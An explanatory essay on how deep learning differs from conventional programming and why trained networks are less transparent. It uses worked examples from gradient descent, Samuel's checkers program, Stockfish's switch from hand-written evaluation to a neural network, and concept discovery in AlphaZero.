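# Deep learning compared with conventional programming, and why learned systems are less transparent

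## Written programs and trained networks

In conventional programming, a person works out the steps of a job and writes them down for the computer to carry out. In deep learning, the computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the software's outputs score well on some measure. Both methods can produce software for the same job, and a user may be unable to tell from the outputs which one was used. However, a deep learning system's answers are harder to explain. A programmer can trace a written program line by line, since a person put each line there for a reason. Engineers can also inspect every number in a deep learning system, but nobody chose those numbers individually or recorded reasons for them. Engineers accept this because deep learning works on tasks, such as recognising speech, whose steps people have never managed to write down well.

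### Algorithms, programs and specifications

An *algorithm* is a finite list of unambiguous steps that leads from an input to an output, such as the method of long division taught in schools. A *written program*, or conventional algorithm, is software whose steps a person wrote out explicitly in a form that a machine can execute. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared such a machine to a human clerk who works from a book of rules and may not depart from them. The machine uses a table of instructions instead of a book. One instruction might be to add the numbers in storage positions 6809 and 4302 and store the sum in 4302. In code, it could read 6809430217, where the final 17 specifies the operation. Turing wrote that to make a machine imitate a person doing a complex job, one asks the person how he does it and translates the answer into such a table, which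 assumes that the person can explain how he does it.

A *specification* states what a system must do, precisely enough to check the system against it, but does not prescribe the steps. A specification for sorting a list might require the output to hold exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Dozens of different programs meet it, and a tester can check any of them without knowing how it works. For many tasks, people have neither a program nor a specification. No one has a checkable statement of which arrangements of pixels count as a photograph of a cat, although almost anyone could sort photographs by whether they show one.

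### One small task, written and learned

Tripling a number is a task small enough to do by hand. The written program for it takes two lines of Python.

```python
def triple(x):
    return 3 * x
```

The programmer knew the rule, and the 3 is in the code because the programmer typed it.

The learned version starts from a formula with a gap in it:

$$y = w \cdot x$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $w$ is a *weight*, an adjustable number (also known as a *parameter*). Suppose that $w$ starts at 1, so that the formula returns whatever goes in. The computer never receives the rule "multiply by three". It receives one example: for the input 2, the output should be 6. *Training* is the automatic adjustment of the weight to do better on that example, and it needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from what was wanted. A common choice is the squared error:

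$$L = (2w - 6)^2$$

With $w = 1$ the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. To find out which way to move $w$, training uses the slope of the loss, meaning the rate at which $L$ changes as $w$ increases. Calculus gives

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 4\,(2w - 6),$$

which at $w = 1$ comes to −16. The minus sign means that the loss falls as $w$ rises, so $w$ should go up. Training moves it against the slope, by a fraction of the slope's value. That fraction is the *step size*, here 0.1:

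$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.1 \times (-16) = 2.6$$

The same calculation starting from 2.6 gives 2.92, and the one after that gives 2.984.

| Updates so far | Weight $w$ | Output for $x = 2$ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each update removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so the weight never exactly reaches 3 but soon gets as close as needed. This procedure is called *gradient descent* ("gradient" is another word for slope). With a step size of 0.25, the weight would jump from 1 to 5 and back forever, and with any larger step size it would move further from 3 with every update.

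A person still supplied much of the solution here, most importantly the form of the answer, $w \cdot x$. If the form had included a second adjustable number, as in $y = w \cdot x + b$, then $w = 1$ and $b = 4$ would fit the single example exactly as well as $w = 3$ and $b = 0$.

Anyone who opens the file containing the learned rule finds a one-line formula and the number 2.984, and can see that the rule multiplies by roughly three. So learning alone does not make a system opaque. *Transparency* is the degree to which a person can find out how a system produces its outputs, and *opacity* is the lack of it. Writing a program by hand doesn't make it transparent to everybody, either. Turing mentions a small program of his own on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He could predict its replies because he had the instructions,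 but he wrote that he would defy anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one.

### From one weight to a trillion

A *neural network* is a function built from many simple arithmetic units, each of which does slightly more than the formula above. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight, adds up the results and an adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve replaces negative sums with zero. The units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes the raw input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the one before it, until the last produces the final output. Without the curve, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Deep learning means training networks that have several layers between input and output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, in their *Nature*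 review article *Deep Learning*, describe such networks as learning representations of the data at multiple levels of abstraction.

With many layers it is no longer obvious how a weight near the input affects the loss, since its effect passes through everything above it. *Backpropagation* works this out in two passes. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the procedure. The forward pass runs an example through the network and keeps the output of every unit. The backward pass begins at the top, where the slope of the loss is simply the actual output minus the wanted one (their loss is half the squared error, which gets rid of the factor of 2 in the example above). From there it goes down one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. If $x_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, $y_i$ is the output of a unit $i$ below it,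 $w_{ji}$ is the weight between them and $E$ is the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}.$$

The left-hand equation gives the slope for the weight, and the right-hand one gives the blame for the next layer down, where the same two equations apply again. Once every weight has a slope, gradient descent moves all of them at once, just as it moved the single $w$. It isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible set of weights, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks very rarely got stuck at a much worse one.

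One of their networks is small enough to understand from its weights. It takes a row of six binary digits and reports whether the row is symmetrical about its middle. It has two units between input and output and seventeen adjustable numbers, counting biases. Training went through the 64 possible rows 1,425 times, and by the end the weights on mirror-image positions had become equal in size and opposite in sign. The inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel to zero in both middle units, which stay off, and the output unit comes on. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so an unsymmetrical row cannot cancel. The researchers hadn't written this method into the network, but they could find it in the weights afterwards and explain it in a paragraph.

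A second network in the same paper, with roughly 600 weights, learned family relationships from two family trees, one English and one Italian. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. The input identified each person only by switching on one of 24 units, which gave no information about the person's nationality, generation or branch of the family. Yet after training, one unit inside the network separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. A property of the input that a network represents internally in this way is called a *feature*. Even with a network this small, the researchers shrank every weight slightly after each update so that only the useful ones stayed large, which made the weights easier to interpret.

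A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, and current ones have over a billion times as many weights as the family-tree network. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). It uses about 55 billion of them to process each *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ergo is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the largest version of the file at 2.22 terabytes. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a count of 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reading out Ergo's weights at one per second would take about 35,000 years, and their number is only one of the reasons such a network is hard to understand.

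### Labels, raw text, and trial and error

Calculating the loss in the tripling example required somebody to know that the answer for 2 was 6. An input paired with its wanted output is called a *labelled example*. Much image recognition relies on labelled examples. People mark thousands of photographs as "cat" or "no cat", and training reduces the mismatch between their labels and the network's outputs. The drawback is the labour of supplying an answer for every example.

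Raw text needs no manual labelling, because it already contains the answers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is large if the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A single page therefore yields hundreds of examples, which is why the first and longest stage in training a language model uses raw text.

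In learning by trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, the system has no right answers to compare its attempts with. Instead, each attempt gets a *reward* (a score), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turing described a machine of this kind, in which a reward signal raises the probability of whatever led up to it and a punishment signal lowers it. He also pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

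When feedback carries little information, it is also hard to tell which part of an attempt deserves the credit. Arthur Samuel (1959) describes this problem in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, about a program that learned partly by playing against itself. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the position with a score it had reached by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights according to the difference. In the first series of tests, it tended to credit positions that permitted a spectacular move, although the quiet moves that prepared for it deserved the credit. Samuel reduced the problem by extending the comparison back over more moves until the difference was large enough to be meaningful. He admitted that he had no precise way of assigning credit correctly.

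Developers often train one network with all three kinds of signal. SourceForge's *MAI 1 preview*, a page of product listings and so not the strongest source, reports that the language model Qwen2.5-Max was trained first on over 20 trillion tokens of text, then on labelled examples, and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on people's judgements of the model's answers.

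### What stops changing, and what people still write

The term "self-learning" properly means only that a system improved by training instead of by hand-written rules, not that it keeps improving as people use it. In most deployed networks, training is over and the weights are fixed. Everyone who downloads the same version of Ergo has the same 1.1 trillion weights, and conversations with it don't change them. A chat assistant that appears to remember its user from last week has usually received stored notes as part of its input. The network itself improves when its developer trains and releases a new version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral trained Large 4 for three extra weeks before publishing the weights, which raised its coding scores.

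Samuel's program was one exception. It had two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha proved the better player. Alpha also played the human opponents, so the program kept learning in use. When Samuel measured how well Alpha played against recorded master games, though, he switched the learning off, which made the test easier because Alpha no longer changed during it.

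A trained network also depends on a large amount of ordinary written software. People write the *architecture*, which sets the number of layers and units and how they connect. They write the training code, including the backpropagation step and the choice of step size, and they write the loss or the reward. They also write the surrounding code that cuts text into tokens, runs the arithmetic, and shows the result on a screen. All of this is as readable as any other program. Training consists of running a written program, and it can be exactly repeatable. In an announcement reprinted by eTeknix, Amazon describes the system that ran the first stage of Ergo's training as "bitwise deterministic", meaning that the same code and data would produce the same weights down to the last binary digit. Chance therefore does not explain why the trained network is hard to read.

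Turing had already addressed how a machine with fixed rules can change its rules. He answered that the rules that change are more modest ones, valid only temporarily, and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. In a neural network, the training code is like the constitution, and the weights are like the laws passed under it.

The proportion of written instructions to learned weights has shifted enormously since Samuel's day. His appendix lists about 1,100 hand-written instructions for basic play, another 1,400 for input, output and checking moves, and 650 for the procedure that adjusted the weights. That procedure produced 16 weights and chose the 16 properties of the board they applied to. Samuel set one further weight himself, which the program could not change. This was the value of having more pieces than the opponent, and he fixed it because it defined the aim of the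 game for the program. With its sign reversed, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at losing its pieces.

### Where the idea came from

Turing wanted a machine that learns partly because writing the whole program by hand would take too much labor. He guessed that a program able to hold a convincing conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to build a simple "child machine" and educate it.

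Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though he added that this is achieved only with a struggle. He was making a forecast, as he had taught only one child machine a few things, and by his own account the method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His reasoning depended only on the teacher supplying the lessons without specifying the resulting mechanism, so it applies to learning machines of any size, whether or not they are neural networks.

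Samuel's program, nine years later, was partly written and partly learned. Samuel judged the neural-network approach a long way from practical, so he chose which properties of the board to consider, such as mobility and control of the centre, and the program learned how much weight to give each one. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could play better than he could. Because each weight belonged to a property that Samuel had defined, one could still see from the weights how the program evaluated positions. But he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, so he could not program them. He would have liked the program to invent its own properties, and reported that no satisfactory scheme for this existed.

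The same obstacle appeared on a larger scale in *expert systems*, programs that hold a human specialist's knowledge as explicit facts and rules and reason from them to a conclusion. They succeeded at diagnosing infectious disease from symptoms and at configuring complicated equipment. But they never became ubiquitous, mainly because it is hard to get what experts know into a form that a system can act on, according to *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the website of Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on the problem for his doctorate. People in the field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The retrospective also cites competition from databases, which were much easier to build and maintain. This is one practitioner's view, but the bottleneck fits what Samuel had found with checkers. Turing's method of asking the person and translating the answer fails when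 the person is good at the job but can't explain how they do it.

Backpropagation gave programs a way to produce their own properties, which Samuel had lacked. The units that tracked generation and nationality in the family-tree network were, in his terms, such properties. They came without definitions, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what each one stood for.

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy called training neural networks a new kind of programming. He used "Software 1.0" for code that people write and "Software 2.0" for code written in network weights, which an optimisation procedure finds. He said people had got better results in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and the game of Go after they gave up writing explicit code. He explained that, for a large share of real problems, collecting examples of the desired behaviour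 is much easier than writing the program. When a network fails on a rare case, its developers add more labelled examples of that case and train it again, whereas a conventional programmer would edit a line of code. Among the drawbacks, he noted that developers end up with networks of millions of weights that work well, but "it's very hard to tell how".

Karpathy compared training to *compiling*, the automatic translation of a programmer's source code into the binary file that a machine runs. The dataset and the architecture are the source code, and the finished network is the binary. The comparison fits the way people now distribute these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data, although the report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training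 code together. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model therefore has the binary but not the source. The comparison breaks down when someone tries to learn from the source how the program works. A correct compiler preserves the program's meaning, so a person who reads the source knows what steps the binary will take. Because a dataset contains no steps, a person who read every example in it would know what the network should output in each of those cases, but would still have to find out how the network arrives at that output.

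## The same task done both ways: evaluating chess positions

Stockfish is a free chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) that volunteers develop in public. Until 2020, it used hand-written code to judge how good a position was. That August, its developers added a neural network that does the same job, kept the part of the program that looks ahead, and had the two versions play each other tens of thousands of times. Three years later, they deleted the hand-written code for judging positions. The comparison is unusually close because replacing written software with a network tends to change much else as well.

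### How the engine chooses a move

Stockfish's *search* looks ahead by trying moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, and the *evaluation* scores each position where it stops by how good it is for the player to move. The search then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player picks their best move.

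Alpha-beta pruning lets the search skip most positions. Suppose the search has found a move that leaves White at least half a pawn ahead. It then tries another move, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for Black. Black could choose that reply, so the new move is worse for White than the old one, and the search can reject it without examining Black's other replies.

According to Stockfish's announcement of the network, either evaluation could supply the scores for this same search. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the network takes longer to compute. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that the engine examined about 100 million positions per second with the written evaluation and about 50 million with the network. Both versions get the same amount of time in a match, so the version with the network has to make up for examining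 about half as many positions.

### The written evaluation

Claude Shannon remarked in 1950 that chess had no known evaluation that was both simple and exact, and probably never would, but that any good player could make an approximate one (quoted in Cafiero, 2026, *Chess*, university course notes). The crudest version adds up the pieces, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Stockfish's developers added many other considerations over the years.

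Stockfish's 2022 source code includes a function that prints the hand-written evaluation as a table of thirteen named terms, including material, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and king safety. The final score is White's terms minus Black's, with a few adjustments.

In one middlegame position, each side has thirteen pieces, counting the king and pawns. White's pawns are on a2, d5, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black's are on a7, b7, e5, f7, g7 and h7. A black knight on d6 stands directly in front of White's d5 pawn.

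The d5 pawn is a *passed pawn*, which no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board. The code gives 64 points for a passed pawn on the fifth rank and subtracts 13 for each file between the pawn and the nearer edge of the board. There are three such files, which leaves 25 points. If the knight moved away and left the pawn a clear path that Black did not attack, the pawn would gain at least another 119 points.

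For *space*, the code counts squares on the four central files in a player's own part of the board, leaving out those that the player's pawns occupy or enemy pawns attack. A square shortly behind one of the player's own pawns counts twice if no enemy piece attacks it. Assuming that no piece interferes with the squares that count twice, White has 12 and Black has 7. The code multiplies each count by a factor that depends on the number of pieces (13) and the number of pawns that block each other (2, on e4 and e5):

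$$\frac{(13 - 3 + 2)^2}{16} = 9.$$

White therefore gets 108 points for space, and Black gets 63.

The *king safety* score starts from a danger total, $D$, for each king. For example, each weakly defended square near the king adds 183 to the total, and the total falls by 873 if the opponent has no queen. If $D$ is over 100, the middlegame penalty is $D^2/4096$. If $D$ is 640 for Black's king and less than 100 for White's, Black loses 100 points and White loses none.

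| Term | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed pawns | 25 | 0 | +25 |
| Space | 108 | 63 | +45 |
| King safety | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| Sum | 133 | −37 | +170 |

White is ahead by 170 points on these terms. For comparison, the same code deducts at least 55 points for a rook trapped by its own king. The full calculation also has a second set of values for the endgame and blends the two sets as pieces leave the board. But even this simplified table shows a reason for the score that a player can act on. If Black brings up a defender and halves the danger total to 320, the penalty falls from 100 to 25, and White's lead shrinks to 95.

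The names in the table are easier to explain than the numbers. Developers tested small changes to values like the 183 by having versions of the engine play each other, rather than deriving the values from the principles of chess. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* notes that many of the proposed changes to the program were small adjustments of this kind. So a programmer could explain what the 183 multiplies and why it belongs in the sum, but could only point to test results to justify its exact size.

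### The network

The network that replaced this code is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Each of its inputs is either on or off and stands for a simple fact, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". None stands for space or king safety. For each of the 64 squares the king can occupy, there are 640 inputs for the other piece, which can be any of 10 kinds (five for each side) on any of 64 squares. One further input per king square does nothing and seems to be left over from the version for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. That makes 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. The network uses two such sets, one from the viewpoint of each king.

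Each input has 256 weights in the first layer. For each king, the network adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, which gives 256 numbers. It limits the resulting 512 numbers to the range from 0 to 127 and passes them through a layer of 32 units, another layer of 32, and then a single unit whose output is the score. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights (41,024 × 256), and the rest of the network has only about 17,500.

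A network of this size would normally be too slow for a program that scores millions of positions per second. But an ordinary move switches one input off and another on in each set, so the engine can update the first layer for that set by subtracting 256 numbers and adding 256 others. A capture switches off one more input. cp4space estimates that updating the layer this way is about 10 times faster than adding up all the active inputs again, which is about 1,000 times faster than multiplying out the whole layer. When a king moves, the engine has to add up the active inputs again for that king's set.

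The developers trained the network on positions labelled by the older Stockfish rather than by people. Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth, using its written evaluation, and the network learned to reproduce the resulting scores without searching. The network could become better than the written evaluation because searching several moves ahead corrects some of the mistakes the evaluation makes when applied directly to the same position. But the written evaluation, which contained human chess knowledge, helped to produce every label, so the first network does not show that a machine can learn to judge chess positions without anyone ever having written down how.

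### What the network gained

In the largest test that the developers reported in August 2020, the two versions played 60,000 games, each with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Stockfish's announcement gives the network version's advantage as 92.77 Elo points, plus or minus 2.1 at 95% confidence.

*Elo* is the rating scale that chess players use. A difference of $d$ points predicts the share of the available points that the stronger player will score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

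$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

For $d = 92.77$ this gives 0.630, or about 63%. The results of the games give the same figure:

$$\frac{24{,}193 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 27{,}264}{60{,}000} = 0.630$$

The Elo figure for a match must agree with the score because it is calculated from the score. The calculation still helps show what 93 points means. The version with the written evaluation won or drew almost 60% of the games, but it lost nearly three times as many as it won.

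An Elo difference also depends on the conditions of the match, as Stockfish's FAQ points out. A second test used 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads. The network's advantage was 89.47 points, hardly changed from the first test, although the share of draws rose from 45% to 61%.

The written evaluation was already strong. Stockfish 11, the last release without a network, was by its developers' measurements 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost a well-known match to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught engine. They also estimated that it could hold its own against the human world champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. Doggers reported a gain of about 130 points for the first release with the network in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That figure compares two whole releases, so the 93 points from the direct test are a better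 measure of what the network contributed.

### Deleting the written code

For three years Stockfish contained both evaluations. The developers left the written one unchanged and eventually used it only when one side was clearly winning on material, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes. They removed it in the summer of 2023. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation. The written evaluation was probably the best of its kind, but it made up roughly 25% of the program and no longer added much to the program's strength. They had also hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it had not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. In the worst of these it scored 49.7%, compared with the 50% expected if the two versions were equally strong.

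Stockfish's documentation later put the written evaluation at about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. By the formula above, the network would score about 81% against it. This is compatible with the loss of only 2 points, because by 2023 the engine hardly used the written code. But the 250 points are not a fair measure of the two methods, because the developers stopped working on the written evaluation in 2020 and kept enlarging and retraining the network for three more years. The 93 points from 2020 are a better starting point because they compare a mature written evaluation with one of the first networks.

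Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, though later source code still has a short hand-written function that only counts material. A second, smaller network took over the quick scoring of easily decided positions. The main network has also grown. Its first layer produced 256 numbers per king in 2020 and 520 in Stockfish 14, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and Stockfish's *nnue architecture* file shows a later version with 3,072.

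The source of the labels has changed too. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose network learned from games against itself. The latest release is Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. The developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. Little of the original written evaluation can remain in these labels. The new release also drops the smaller network and gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18.

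Developers have gone back to choosing some of the board properties that the program uses, much as Samuel did for checkers. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers still leave it to training to determine how much a threat is worth and under what circumstances, which produces another set of unnamed weights.

### What users lost

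After Stockfish removed its hand-written evaluation, users could no longer turn off the neural network (Soszynski, 2023, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*). In a computer chess forum discussion of the change, Andrea, who develops the related engine ShashChess, called the removal a very bad idea. He argued that the hand-written evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched the ones in strategy books, and that a developer could turn each of them on or off to imitate a human player of a certain level. He called the network a black box, with thousands of factors and weights "both unknown".

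The last part is not quite right, because anyone can download the weights. But the weights come with no stated connection to ideas such as king safety, so a user can't switch off a group of them to get an opponent who neglects his king. Andrea's main point is sounder. He accepted that the written evaluation was weaker but maintained that it was still better than any human, and an amateur who wants to know why a move is bad gains nothing from another 250 points of strength. Another member compared the mixed evaluation with the network alone, using the same search for both, and found the network clearly better on his test positions. The two members were judging the change by different purposes, and the developers had chosen playing strength. Because the program is open source, Andrea could keep the old evaluation as an option in ShashChess.

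Much of Stockfish stayed as readable as before. People still write the search, and the engine still prints the line of best moves the search has found for both players. In one of the positions from the forum, the copy with the mixed evaluation began its line by taking a knight with the queen, and after 38 seconds it evaluated White as losing by 2.85. The copy with only the network began with a quiet rook move and evaluated the game as level after 3 seconds. Anyone can play through the two lines on a board and see where they lead. According to Stockfish's notes for version 17.1, an earlier release improved these lines so that they run all the way to checkmate whenever the engine announces one.

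A line of moves is a full explanation if it ends in checkmate or wins a queen. But many lines end in a quiet position where White is better by, say, 0.6. The old evaluation would have divided that 0.6 into king safety, space and so on. A user of the current version can remove a piece and see how the score changes, but has to infer the reasons.

### Getting concepts back out of AlphaZero

Researchers have recovered some chess ideas from a different network, AlphaZero's. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no hand-written evaluation. It started with random weights and played against itself. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both outputs to choose a move. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the search's move and the game's result. The improved network plays stronger games in the next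 round, which are used to train it further. Any chess ideas in AlphaZero's weights therefore came from this process, and some of them might be new to people.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. An earlier version of their work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method in detail. The method, one of several for reading a trained network, assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the numbers that a layer produces. One of the later layers in AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list $z$ of 16,384 numbers. A concept is another list $v$ of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the strength of the concept in that position.

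To find $v$, the researchers took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. (They equate this gap with an expected score of 0.68, but the standard formula gives 0.61.) For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a $v$ with few non-zero entries that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{chosen}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

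at every step $t$ of the lines. If AlphaZero plays a certain way in order to gain something, that something should be more present in the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.

They first tried the approach on concepts that already had names. For the presence of a particular piece, the direction was correct in 99% of new cases. For a set of concepts taken from Stockfish, the figure was only 76%, so some familiar ideas were harder to find as directions.

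The researchers applied two filters to the unnamed directions, most of which were of no use. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if this student became better at unseen examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts could be built just as well from the patterns in human games as from those in AlphaZero's own games. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

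Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. They first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen in total |
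|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but these percentages represent very few puzzles. They are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more puzzle than before. On those numbers, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The puzzles before and after practice were different and may not have been equally hard, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

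One of the puzzles illustrates what the players learned. A grandmaster wanted to develop his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra bishop move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the cover around Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and he solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

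A lesson on another concept, which involved playing for space while behind on material, failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players put king safety first in such positions, while AlphaZero gives priority to space and active pieces.

The researchers could describe these concepts only by studying the example positions and checking which named concepts, such as space or king safety, tended to occur with them. Stockfish's old evaluation was built from named concepts like these, and its developers could print how much each one contributed to any score. A team of specialists obtained only a few concepts from AlphaZero, each as a direction and a set of puzzles, and together these do not explain how the network scores a position.

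## How a goal is given without an exact specification

Chess has an exact goal. The rules define checkmate, so a program can work out who won, and AlphaZero could train on the results of its own games. Most everyday work has no such rule. An experienced nurse can see that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, but probably couldn't write a test for it that a computer could apply. Developers have several ways of conveying what they want when they train networks on tasks like this.

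### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, used the word *tacit* for knowledge that people have but cannot tell, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which they can set out as rules. He gave cycling and swimming as examples. He knew how to ride a bicycle but could not explain how he kept his balance. Another of his examples was that people can pick out a face they know among thousands, usually with no idea how they do it.

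The economist David Autor writes in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that conventional computers cheaply and reliably carry out any task that people can encode as explicit rules, so they replaced many clerical, administrative and production workers. They made little headway with tasks whose rules people cannot state, such as telling jokes or recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. Autor calls this obstacle *Polanyi's paradox*. It protected work at both ends of the pay scale, because doctors choosing a treatment and cleaners tidying a room both rely on judgement that nobody has reduced to rules. Most adults can learn to clean with little training and few can learn oncology, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

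*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, still uses Polanyi's distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. Autor thinks AI reverses the traditional pattern, because it acquires tacit knowledge from examples but cannot be trusted with facts and numbers. His remark about numbers holds less well now that language models have improved quickly at mathematics, partly because developers can check the answers automatically.

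Tacit knowledge can follow an exact procedure that nobody has stated. Turing agreed that no one could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can follow consciously, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which hold whether or not the person knows them. A cyclist's balance may well follow such laws. A trained network does, because its weights fix exactly how it responds to every input. The developer has to find suitable weights without being able to state the procedure.

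### Labelled examples

To build a system that matches baby photographs to adults, developers could start with pairs of photographs for which somebody knows the answer. They would label each pair $y = 1$ if both photographs show the same person and $y = 0$ if they don't. The labels can come from the names in family albums, so the people who supply them don't need to be good at recognising faces.

For each pair, the network computes a probability $p$ that the two people are the same. The usual loss for a yes-or-no answer is the *cross-entropy*:

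$$L = -\,y \ln p - (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that the two people are the same, and they are, the loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. If they are different, it is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. A confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

The trained network takes two new photographs and returns the probability that they show the same person. Someone still has to decide how high that probability must be to count as a match, and a border agency would presumably set a higher threshold than someone sorting a photo album. But nobody ever has to specify which features of a face stay the same from infancy.

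### Predicting the next word

The same formula works on raw text. Suppose the text reads "She had forgotten her umbrella, so she got", and the next word is "soaked". If the network gave "soaked" a probability of 0.2 and "wet" a probability of 0.5, the loss is again $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. It would have been 0.69 if the writer had chosen "wet". (Real systems predict tokens instead of whole words.)

To do well on that sentence, the model needs weights that reflect something about English grammar and about rain. In another passage, the missing token might be the answer to a sum or the name of a river. The developers don't have to list these skills or decide how to represent them, because learning each one lowers the same loss.

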